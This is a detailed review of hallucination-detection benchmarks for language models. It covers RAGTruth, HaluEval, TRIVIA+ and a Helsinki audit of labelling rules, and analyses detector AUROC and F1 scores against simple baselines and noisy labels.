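Dubanowska's team built a naive classifier that flags every business description and passes everything else. It flags 123 of the 226 responses with hallucinations (54%) and 27 of the 224 without (12%). For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, so the naive classifier's AUROC is (0.54 + 0.88)/2, or 0.71. On the same data, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.70. The best method, ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on its source versus its memory, had 0.75.

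A version of ReDeEP with an overall AUROC of 0.73 scored 0.40 on business descriptions, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The overall figure can be higher than all three because it also compares responses from different tasks. A random hallucinated response is usually a business description and a random response without hallucinations usually isn't, so a detector can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving business descriptions higher scores. This is easy to do from activations, since a simple probe could use them to identify whether the task was a business description without error on the test set.

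Simple probes still did better than chance within a single task. Logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on business descriptions and 0.64 on summaries. But when it was trained on one task and tested on another, its AUROC fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. SAPLMA did somewhat better in one case, with 0.65 on business descriptions after training on summaries. Probes trained on all of RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

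These results make the near-chance scores in PARALLAX less surprising, but they also suggest that its tests were harsher than necessary. Dubanowska's team used activations from the model that had written the responses. RAGTruth's responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the 12 models in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed the stored responses through Llama-3.3-70B, so their probes measured one model's activations on text that another model wrote and could not access any sign of uncertainty in the original generator.

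Their test set was also small. They describe holding out a fifth of each corpus, which for RAGTruth is 100 responses, about 31 of them hallucinated. With so few responses, a detector that guesses at random would usually get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, and one with a true AUROC of 0.62 could easily score 0.55. The results rule out strong detection by most of these methods, but not weak detection like that found by Dubanowska's team.

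### Detectors that read the source

Entailment models and many LLM judges compare the output with the source, but probes do not, so the failure of probes implies little about how well those other detectors work. In one RAGTruth item, the data for an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara lists its Wi-Fi as "no", but Llama-2-7B described it as having free Wi-Fi. The model may have been confident, since many restaurants have free Wi-Fi, and its activations and word probabilities might then look normal. To catch the error, a detector that reads the source only has to find the line about Wi-Fi.

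Ravi and colleagues used RAGTruth to test several judges that read the source, along with Lynx, a detector they had trained. GPT-4-Turbo had an accuracy of 85.0%, GPT-4o 84.3% and the larger version of Lynx 80.2%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because only 160 of the 900 responses are hallucinated and a judge that never flagged anything would score 82.2%. Still, to beat that baseline, a judge has to flag hallucinated responses at more than 4.6 times the rate at which it flags sound ones (740/160 = 4.6). Both GPT-4 models beat the baseline, but not by a wide margin.

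A detector that reads the source can still do much worse on natural errors than on constructed ones. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the smaller version of Lynx had a balanced accuracy of 87.0% on HaluEval, where the errors are constructed, and 58.9% on RAGTruth, where they are natural. Its accuracy on RAGTruth was 81.1%. Together, the two RAGTruth figures imply that it caught only about 24% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound responses.

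Other detectors of this kind do better. In tests by Tamber's team, even the much smaller HHEM-2.1-Open did somewhat better than Lynx on RAGTruth's summaries. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compared five kinds of detector, including LLM judges, HHEM and Lynx, on six applications in which a model answers from retrieved documents. Some of the detectors consistently found incorrect answers with high precision and recall. The evidence from RAGTruth counts against probes meant to work on any task, and is mixed for detectors that compare an answer with its source.

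### Controls for a constructed test set

The most useful control is a classifier given only the answer. Without the source or the question, it usually can't determine whether an answer is supported, so a high score means that the wording reveals the label. The classifier must be trained on the answers to some questions and tested on the answers to the rest. If the two answers to one question were split up, training on "U.S. Highway 70" could help it classify "U.S. Highway 60" in the test. Unlike TxtEmb, this control scores each answer separately and needs no reference answer, so it also works on natural errors such as those in RAGTruth.

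A length baseline is even simpler: it scores each answer by its number of words. In the three HaluEval pairs described above, the hallucinated answers have 3, 2 and 13 words and the right ones have 3, 1 and 3, assuming the right answer about the skyscrapers is "New York City". If each hallucinated answer is compared with each right one, the hallucinated answer is longer in five of the nine comparisons and tied in two. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 6/9, or 0.67. Three pairs are too few to draw conclusions about HaluEval as a whole, but the same calculation on all 10,000 would take seconds. If length predicted the label, the benchmark's builders could rewrite the longer answers or report results only for pairs of similar length.

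A detector can beat these baselines and still rely partly on a shortcut. Controlled edits test for this more directly. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that are supposed to judge a model's written reasoning. They replaced the final answer with the correct one in one test and deleted the steps that announce the answer in another. Neither edit changed the reasoning itself, so a detector that was judging it should have kept most of its accuracy. Several detectors' AUROC changed substantially, which suggests that they had been relying on the final answer. A similar test for HaluEval would be to rewrite the right and wrong answers in the same style and length, then run the detector again.

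None of these controls can show that constructed errors resemble the ones a detector will encounter in use, which requires a test on natural errors. HaluBench already includes 160 hallucinated RAGTruth responses that provide such a test, but they have almost no effect on the overall score. Reporting results on them separately would measure a detector's sensitivity to within about six percentage points if it catches 80% of them. Dubanowska and colleagues go further and recommend always testing a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. Xu's team did this with FaithBench, where their detector did much worse than on HaluEval.

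## TRIVIA+: natural errors in long documents

Finding natural errors takes even more reading when the source documents are long. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers to questions about documents of up to 94,000 characters, and human annotators labelled 1,123 of the answers (35%) as unfaithful. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, present it along with a list of properties that a detection benchmark should have. (They work at Amazon and are not the team that built MHaluBench, whose first author is also called Chen.)

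### Criteria for a detection benchmark

Friel and Sanyal (2023) compiled an earlier list of this kind in *ChainPoll*. They worked at Galileo, a company whose platform includes hallucination detection. They reviewed 15 datasets, looking for tasks that were hard for the models of the day, relevant to practical use and varied. The four datasets that met these criteria form RealHall: questions about Covid-19 with retrieved documents, reasoning questions about a passage (DROP), trivia questions without documents (TriviaQA), and prompts that people had written for a chatbot.

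Friel and Sanyal rejected HaluEval because its errors don't represent natural ones. They rejected sets of news summaries because the models that wrote them were out of date. In their check of one such set, SummEval, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of the summaries, but in only 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same articles. Their own detector asks GPT-3.5, typically five times, whether a text contains a hallucination and uses the share of "yes" answers as its score. Its average AUROC on RealHall was 0.781, compared with 0.673 for the next best method.

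RealHall's criteria are about the choice of tasks and do not cover labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ask for seven properties:

1. The errors are natural.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The sources are long, as they often are when a model answers from retrieved documents.
4. There is a training set whose labels contain realistic mistakes.
5. The errors include both contradictions of the source and additions that it doesn't support.
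6. The outputs come from several generators.
7. They cover several subject areas.

They consider the first two essential. The fourth is for detectors that learn from examples, since a company that trains one will rarely have clean labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) provides some evidence for the sixth. Shen scored how well the sentences of an answer matched the retrieved passages. For Llama 2 models, sound answers scored slightly higher on average, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers did. A benchmark with only Llama 2's answers would not have shown this difference, although the GPT-4 result is based on only a handful of hallucinated answers.

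None of the 23 earlier benchmarks in the review has all seven properties, because none provides noisy training labels. Two do publish their annotators' individual votes, which could be used to make such labels. Only five involve answers based on retrieved documents or similar material, and two of those don't release the models' outputs. RAGTruth has every property except the noisy training labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that they based their list on gaps they saw in the literature, so it isn't surprising that only their own benchmark meets it.

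The third property also mixes length with retrieval. The review credits HaluEval with it even though HaluEval's sources average 344 characters. Sources average 1,300 characters for RAGTruth's questions and 9,300 for TRIVIA+, but a minority of very long documents accounts for much of the difference. The median source in TRIVIA+ has 2,800 characters, slightly fewer than the median in Dolly, an earlier set of 100 questions. About 30% of the answers in TRIVIA+ have a source longer than 5,000 characters. The review also leaves out a dataset that Liu, Halder and colleagues built specifically for long sources in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*.

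### From questions to labels

The questions and documents come from five existing datasets: TriviaQA, DROP, Natural Questions, MS MARCO (web searches) and CovidQA. Three models answered the questions: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and a commercial model from 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters, which the team could not name for legal reasons.

The team first had the commercial model answer the questions. They used ROUGE to measure each answer's word overlap with the dataset's reference answer, and kept only the questions where the overlap was below 0.1. An answer that shares few words with the reference is more likely to be wrong, so this gave the annotators more errors to find. The other two models then answered the remaining questions.

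Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The supplementary label is for remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The team then removed the least reliable annotators, and three people labelled each of the remaining items.

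Each sentence gets the label chosen by the majority, and the answer gets the strictest label among its sentences. In a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg, the source supports the dates in the first sentence and the description of the battle as a turning point in the third. The second gives a figure of over 50,000 casualties, which isn't in the source, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated. The standard is strict faithfulness to the source, so an answer that correctly gives the full name of Pixar's chief creative officer also counts as hallucinated if the article gives only his surname. FaithBench would probably classify that addition as benign.

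The annotators found the work hard. After training, they were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two agreed. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, lower than for any of the datasets in SummaC. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses, which implies a kappa of about 0.83 if each marked 43% of the responses as hallucinated. The two kappas may be for different units of text, but RAGTruth's shorter sources were probably easier to check.

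Because each answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, one wrong sentence label is enough to mislabel a sound answer. If three people are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 87% of the time. A sound answer with three sentences would then keep its sound label only about 65% of the time. The actual labels should be better, since the team removed the weakest annotators, but long sound answers are still the most likely to be mislabelled.

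### What the filter leaves out

The errors in TRIVIA+ are natural because nobody told the models to make mistakes. The selection of errors is less natural, because a filter removes answers that overlap too much with the reference answer. It would often remove an answer that repeats the reference and adds one unsupported detail. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may leave out subtle errors of this sort.

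To check whether it made detection easier, they split the answers into two groups by overlap:

| Overlap with the reference | Hallucinated | AUROC, fine-tuned detector | AUROC, SelfCheckGPT with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 37% | 0.775 | 0.791 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20% | 0.723 | 0.772 |

They conclude from these small differences that the filter doesn't favor errors that are easy to detect. But both groups are below the cutoff of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how the detectors would do on the answers that the filter removed. Both detectors also did better where there was less overlap, as would be expected if the filter did favor easy errors. The second group is also small. The overall hallucination rate implies that it has fewer than 100 of the 645 test answers, about 17 of them hallucinated, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.14.

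Of the 224 hallucinated test answers in TRIVIA+, 197 contain a contradiction and 27 contain only unsupported additions, which is the only split that fits the published detection rates. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. The strictest-label rule explains part of the difference, because an answer with both kinds of error counts as contradicted. The filter probably explains some of the rest, since it selects answers that differ from the reference. TRIVIA+ therefore has too few unsupported additions to test detectors on them. The plain LLM judge caught 74% of the additions and 83% of the contradictions, but with 27 additions a gap of that size could easily be chance.

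Most of the hallucinated answers also come from one dataset, DROP (about 60%), and one generator, Mixtral (about 64%). Half of the answers to DROP questions are hallucinated, compared with 14% for CovidQA. As with RAGTruth's business descriptions, this gives detectors a shortcut. A rule that flagged every DROP answer and passed everything else would have a balanced accuracy of about 64% on the full dataset.

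### F1 scores and their baselines

The team tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and three earlier benchmarks. Three of the detectors are versions of a judge that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The plain version has a handwritten prompt, the second also includes three examples that the judge had got wrong, and the third has a prompt rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. SelfCheckGPT checks whether an answer agrees with three other generated answers. Another detector is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark's training set.

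The first two rows of this table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The second row is the F1 a detector would get by flagging every answer. The other rows are the published F1 scores.

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated test items | 50% | 18% | 43% | 35% |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
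| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Judge with examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | not tested | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect on HaluEval, but the plain judge scores only 0.825, so the constructed errors are not obvious to a model that only reads the answer and the source. Training on similar items brings the score close to 1, possibly because the detector learns how HaluEval's wrong answers are written.

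The fine-tuned detector has similar F1 scores on RAGTruth (0.671) and TRIVIA+ (0.663), but the RAGTruth score is a much better result because flagging everything would score only 0.30 there, compared with 0.52 on TRIVIA+. The detector's balanced accuracy is about 81% on RAGTruth and 74% on TRIVIA+. The plain judge's F1 rises from 0.617 on RAGTruth to 0.694 on TRIVIA+, while its balanced accuracy falls from 82.5% to 76.6%.

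TRIVIA+ isn't harder for every detector, though. SelfCheckGPT with Claude has an AUROC of 0.586 on RAGTruth and 0.795 on TRIVIA+.

The 18% for RAGTruth differs from the 29.1% that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list for the dataset. The higher figure covers all 5,934 answers to RAGTruth's questions, including the training set, and hallucinations are less common in the test set. For Llama-2-7B, Niu and colleagues count 510 hallucinated answers out of 989 (52%), but only 52 of the 150 in the test set (35%). The prevalence among the RAGTruth items in HaluBench is also 18%. The difference matters because flagging everything would score 0.45 at a prevalence of 29.1%, well above SelfCheckGPT's 0.346. At 18%, SelfCheckGPT does slightly better than flagging everything.

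On TRIVIA+, the plain judge has the highest F1 even though it uses no labelled examples. Its competitors also had an advantage, because the team chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector by maximizing F1 on the test set. The judge answers only yes or no, so it had no threshold to tune. Still, each F1 has a margin of error of about 0.045, so the gap between 0.694 and 0.663 could be chance. Niu and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B could compete with prompts to GPT-4. The newer results suggest that better general-purpose models have reduced the benefit of training a detector, at least on TRIVIA+. On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned detector still has the highest F1 and AUROC.

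Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that detectors have ample room for improvement. Wrong labels may account for some of the detectors' apparent mistakes. With one label in ten wrong in each class, even a perfect detector would have an F1 of only about 0.86 on TRIVIA+. Stronger judges than Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also available now.

### Longer documents

All the detectors had lower F1 scores when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. The share of hallucinated answers also falls with length, which lowers F1 on its own:

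| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Flag everything | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Plain judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Judge with examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

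On the whole test set, the plain judge has a sensitivity of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. If both rates were the same at every length, its F1 would fall by 0.09, from 0.73 for the shortest sources to 0.64 for the longest. Its actual drop is also 0.09, so these results give no evidence that the judge is worse at detecting hallucinations in long documents. The same calculation explains about 0.09 of the fine-tuned detector's drop of 0.22 and 0.08 of SelfCheckGPT's drop of 0.23, and the rest is probably because these two detectors do perform worse on long documents.

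This estimate is rough because the hallucination rates by length cover all 3,224 answers, while the F1 scores cover only the 645 test answers, of which perhaps 200 have long sources. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each length would settle the question.

The fine-tuned detector also had a disadvantage on long sources, because the team left the longest 16% of examples out of its training. ReDeEP, the method that estimates how much a model relies on its source, has to store the model's attention values, which takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length. Between 14% and 22% of the test answers, depending on the size of the model, didn't fit on a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, and the team gave these a neutral score of 0.5.

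With Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.737 on all three RAGTruth tasks and 0.593 on TRIVIA+. Part of the drop comes from answers ReDeEP could not process. Another part may come from the absence in TRIVIA+ of the shortcut found in RAGTruth's business descriptions. Flagging every DROP answer would score above 0.593 on TRIVIA+.

### Labels with mistakes in them

TRIVIA+ comes with four sets of noisy labels. The first contains the verdicts of an LLM judge. The second uses the labels of randomly picked annotators wherever they differ from the final labels. The third replaces final labels with dissenting ones at random, and the fourth flips labels at random. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues give the noise level as 15% for all four sets, but they also report that the judge's labels are 74.9% accurate, which means about 25% of them are wrong.

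They first trained Mistral-7B on each set and tested it on the human labels. Its F1 was 0.663 with clean training labels, 0.643 with the judge's labels, 0.638 and 0.632 with the two kinds of human dissent, and 0.631 with random flips. In their summary of findings, the team writes that item-dependent noise hinders detection significantly, as opposed to random noise. Their results section reports no significant difference between the two, which is consistent with the F1 scores. On a test set of this size, even the drop from clean to noisy labels could be due to chance.

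Mistakes in the test labels had a much larger effect. The team scored the same detectors against the judge's labels and against the human ones:

| Detector | F1, judge's labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with examples | 0.929 | 0.692 | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 | 74.7% | 75.7% |
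| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 68.5% | 72.7% |

The labels appear to come from the plain judge, which has the same 74.9% accuracy. The two judges at the top of the table use the same model with different prompts, and they repeat most of the plain judge's mistakes. The judge with examples agrees with the plain judge on 93% of the answers. Given how often each is wrong, both must be wrong on about 22% of the answers, which is nearly nine in ten of the plain judge's mistakes. When the plain judge supplies the labels, all of these shared mistakes count as correct.

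SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector also have a higher F1 against the judge's labels than against human labels, but their accuracy is lower. The judge flags about 47% of the answers, while people flagged 35%, and this raises the F1 of a detector that flags every answer from 0.52 to 0.64. The judge with the rewritten prompt would score far above SelfCheckGPT on the judge's labels, but the two are about equal on human labels.

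Labels from dissenting annotators caused much less distortion than random flips. The plain judge's F1 was 0.694 with the final labels, 0.680 with the labels of randomly chosen dissenters, and 0.609 with random flips. The team suggests that people disagree mainly about hard answers, where detectors' mistakes in both directions offset each other, while random flips also affect easy answers that detectors get right.

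Some published benchmarks start from a judge's labels. *LUMINA* (2025) describes one called HalluRAG, in which GPT-4o labelled the answers and people then verified the labels. Any mistakes the people checking missed would favor detectors based on GPT-4o.

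## The Helsinki audit: how answers come to be labelled hallucinated

Many tests of hallucination detectors use no human labels. Researchers have a generator answer questions from a dataset that includes a short reference answer for each one, then automatically compare each generated answer with its reference. They treat the result as the truth and score detectors against it. The detectors do not see the reference, so any mistake in the comparison looks like a mistake by the detector.

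Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues at the University of Helsinki audited this procedure in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). They compared several kinds of automatic label with human labels for the same 900 answers.

### Comparing an answer with its reference

The traditional way to compare an answer with a reference is word overlap, usually measured with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Precision is the sequence's share of the words in the answer, recall is its share of the words in the reference, and the score is their F1. An answer that scores below a threshold counts as hallucinated. Some researchers instead give the reference and the answer to an entailment model or an LLM judge.

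*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that word overlap mislabels. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The generator answers with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. The two answers share one word, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.15. That is below the common threshold of 0.3, so the generator's answer is labelled hallucinated.

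The same arithmetic works for any answer of n words that contains a one-word reference:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (1/n) × 1 / (1/n + 1) = 2 / (n + 1)

At a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer of this kind fails if it is longer than five words. A wrong answer can pass if it shares enough words with the reference. For example, one generator was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has and answered "23 episodes", while the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5.

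Whether "23 episodes" counts as a hallucination depends on which paper's rule applies. According to Valjakka and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen accept any answer that scores above 0.3. Yin and colleagues accept 0.5 or more in their main experiments. The answer would pass under both rules. It would fail under the rule used by the developers of EigenScore, a detector that measures how much a generator's activations vary between sampled answers, because they require a score above 0.5. They also report results using a threshold of 0.9 on the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Two papers can therefore use the same dataset and generator but test detectors against different labels.

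### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Choosing a better threshold does not settle what the label should mean. Valjakka's team turns the distinction between faithfulness and factuality into two rules for labelling an answer. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support any one of its claims. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R supports c, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts c. An answer is hallucinated if:

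- Reference faithfulness: there is a claim c such that R ⊭ c
- Factual correctness: there is a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

A claim can lack support without being contradicted, and that is where the rules part. One question in the audit asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A generator answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference supports the claim about the river. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim about Victoria, which is true. The answer is therefore hallucinated under the first rule and sound under the second. Variations on the answer show where the rules agree:

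| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Sound | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucinated | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Sydney | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Faithfulness makes more sense for a summary, because the generator was given the article and its output was supposed to stick to it. Here the generator was not given the answer key with the word "Melbourne", so there was no reason for its answer to contain only what is in the key. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as a standard for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but label answers by faithfulness to a reference of a few words.

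### The audit's human labels

The 900 answers come from three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which each answered the same 300 questions. About a third of the questions come from TriviaQA, a third from TruthfulQA and a third from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking each against the reference first and using Wikipedia or the web when the reference was not enough to judge a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed on 271 of these, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The first annotator found hallucinations in 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's.

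The length limit cut off 258 answers, most of them to TruthfulQA questions. These were harder for both people and judges to label. The two annotators' kappa was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on truncated ones.

### One judge, two prompts

Valjakka's team gave seven LLM judges the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt tells the judge that "absent" is not the same as "contradicted" and gives it a series of yes-or-no questions to work through. These are the kappas between the automatic labels and the human ones:

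| Source of labels | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual-correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
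| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual-correctness prompt | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 hallucinations that people had found in Mistral's 300 answers, but it also wrongly flagged 144 other answers, for a total of 297. These verdicts would put Mistral's hallucination rate at 99% instead of 51%, and Gemma's at 79% instead of 38%.

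The prompt told GPT-5.4 to flag unsupported claims, and almost every sentence-length answer contains something that a reference of a few words does not support, so its errors do not show that it is a poor judge. Claude Opus 4.7 got closer to the human labels with the same prompt, apparently because it took the instruction less literally. Both models' errors count as errors only by the factual-correctness standard. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for reference faithfulness, so the audit cannot show which model would do better by that standard.

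The entailment model flagged about 96% of all answers, for much the same reason as GPT-5.4. ROUGE-L did better, but only because the team tuned its threshold to human labels. The tuned thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in published work. At 0.07, a correct answer containing a one-word reference can be up to 27 words long and still pass. Such low thresholds also let many wrong answers pass, and most of ROUGE-L's remaining errors were missed hallucinations.

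The factual-correctness prompt helped most judges, but Llama-3-8B got worse on two of the three sets of answers. It missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Llama-3-8B had followed the prompt correctly in six simple test cases, so it seems to have interpreted the rule as intended. But applying the rule also requires checking whether an added detail is true, and a small model may often lack the knowledge to do that.

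### The rule or the format

The two prompts differ in format as well as in their definition of a hallucination. A judge might do better with the factual-correctness prompt simply because it is longer and leads the judge through the decision. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a step-by-step version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four on the 900 answers. Its kappa with the human labels was:

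| | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the rule from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the long ones. Switching from the short prompts to the long ones barely changed agreement under factual correctness and lowered it under faithfulness. The rule change clearly accounts for the improvement, but it has two parts, and both are probably necessary. The factual-correctness prompts redefine hallucination and also drop the ban on outside knowledge.

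The team also tested directly whether true additions cause the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answers the question, without rewording what was left. People checked the results and threw out two. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the short faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged.

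Additions therefore explain more than half, but not all, of these false alarms. Some of the shortened answers still contained extra material, because the people checking them looked only at whether the core answer remained. Every answer in this experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether shortening answers would also hide real hallucinations. It would hide some, because removing a false date from an otherwise correct answer makes the answer sound.

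### What new labels do to detector scores

Janiak and colleagues had tested how labels affect detectors' results the year before the Helsinki audit, which did not run any detectors. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets and ran several detectors on the answers. They then evaluated the detectors twice, once against labels from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers and the detectors' scores for them were the same both times, so any difference in the results came from the labels.

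These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, when the prompt contained no example answers:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
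| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the generator assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the generator's activations.

Semantic entropy rises from fifth place to first, and perplexity drops from fourth to sixth. Janiak's team reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the fall is 31%.

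Answer length, in the top row, explains much of the change. It is only a baseline, but it beats every real detector on the ROUGE-L labels because those labels depend so heavily on length. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), which depends only on length. Only 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct under the ROUGE-L labels, while the judge accepted 39.0%. EigenScore's correlation with answer length is 0.89 for Mistral, so part of its 0.873 probably came from the same flaw in the labels.

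Length does carry some information. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral on the judge's labels. That was better than EigenScore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635), and close to semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, length did worse than all three. A detector should be able to beat a word count, but Janiak and colleagues show that detectors do not always do so.

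The results are more mixed than the paper's title, which suggests that overlap labels make all detectors look better than they are. For Llama without example answers in the prompt, the average AUROC of perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's, and length-normalized entropy's rose from 0.547 to 0.617. The large drops were mostly for Mistral, whose long answers ROUGE-L handles worst. With example answers in the prompt, both models' answers looked more like the references, and the gaps between AUROCs under the two sets of labels mostly shrank.

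To check the judge's labels, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge's labels matched theirs far better than ROUGE-L's did. Of the answers that the judge flagged, 73.6% were hallucinated, against 40.1% for ROUGE-L. Janiak's team describes the 200 as cases in which the two methods gave conflicting labels. But each method caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, which would be impossible if they had disagreed on every answer, so either the set includes agreements or one of the figures is wrong. In either case, the team did not pick the answers to be typical, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary ones. The experiment is good evidence that detector rankings depend on the labels, but weaker evidence for what the scores would be with perfect labels.

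### OpenHalDet and its shared protocol

When each paper chooses its own generator, prompt, threshold and dataset, a difference between two published scores may have little to do with the detectors. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, tested its detector on biographies written by GPT-3, while HaloScope used answers to questions from Llama 2 and OPT models. OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues (a different team from HaluEval's), runs 16 detectors under one protocol. It covers 17 datasets, eight for question answering and the rest for tasks such as summarization, mathematics, code and calling software tools. Four generators answer everything, and a fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, answers a selection. Detectors that need repeated samples all get the same five samples.

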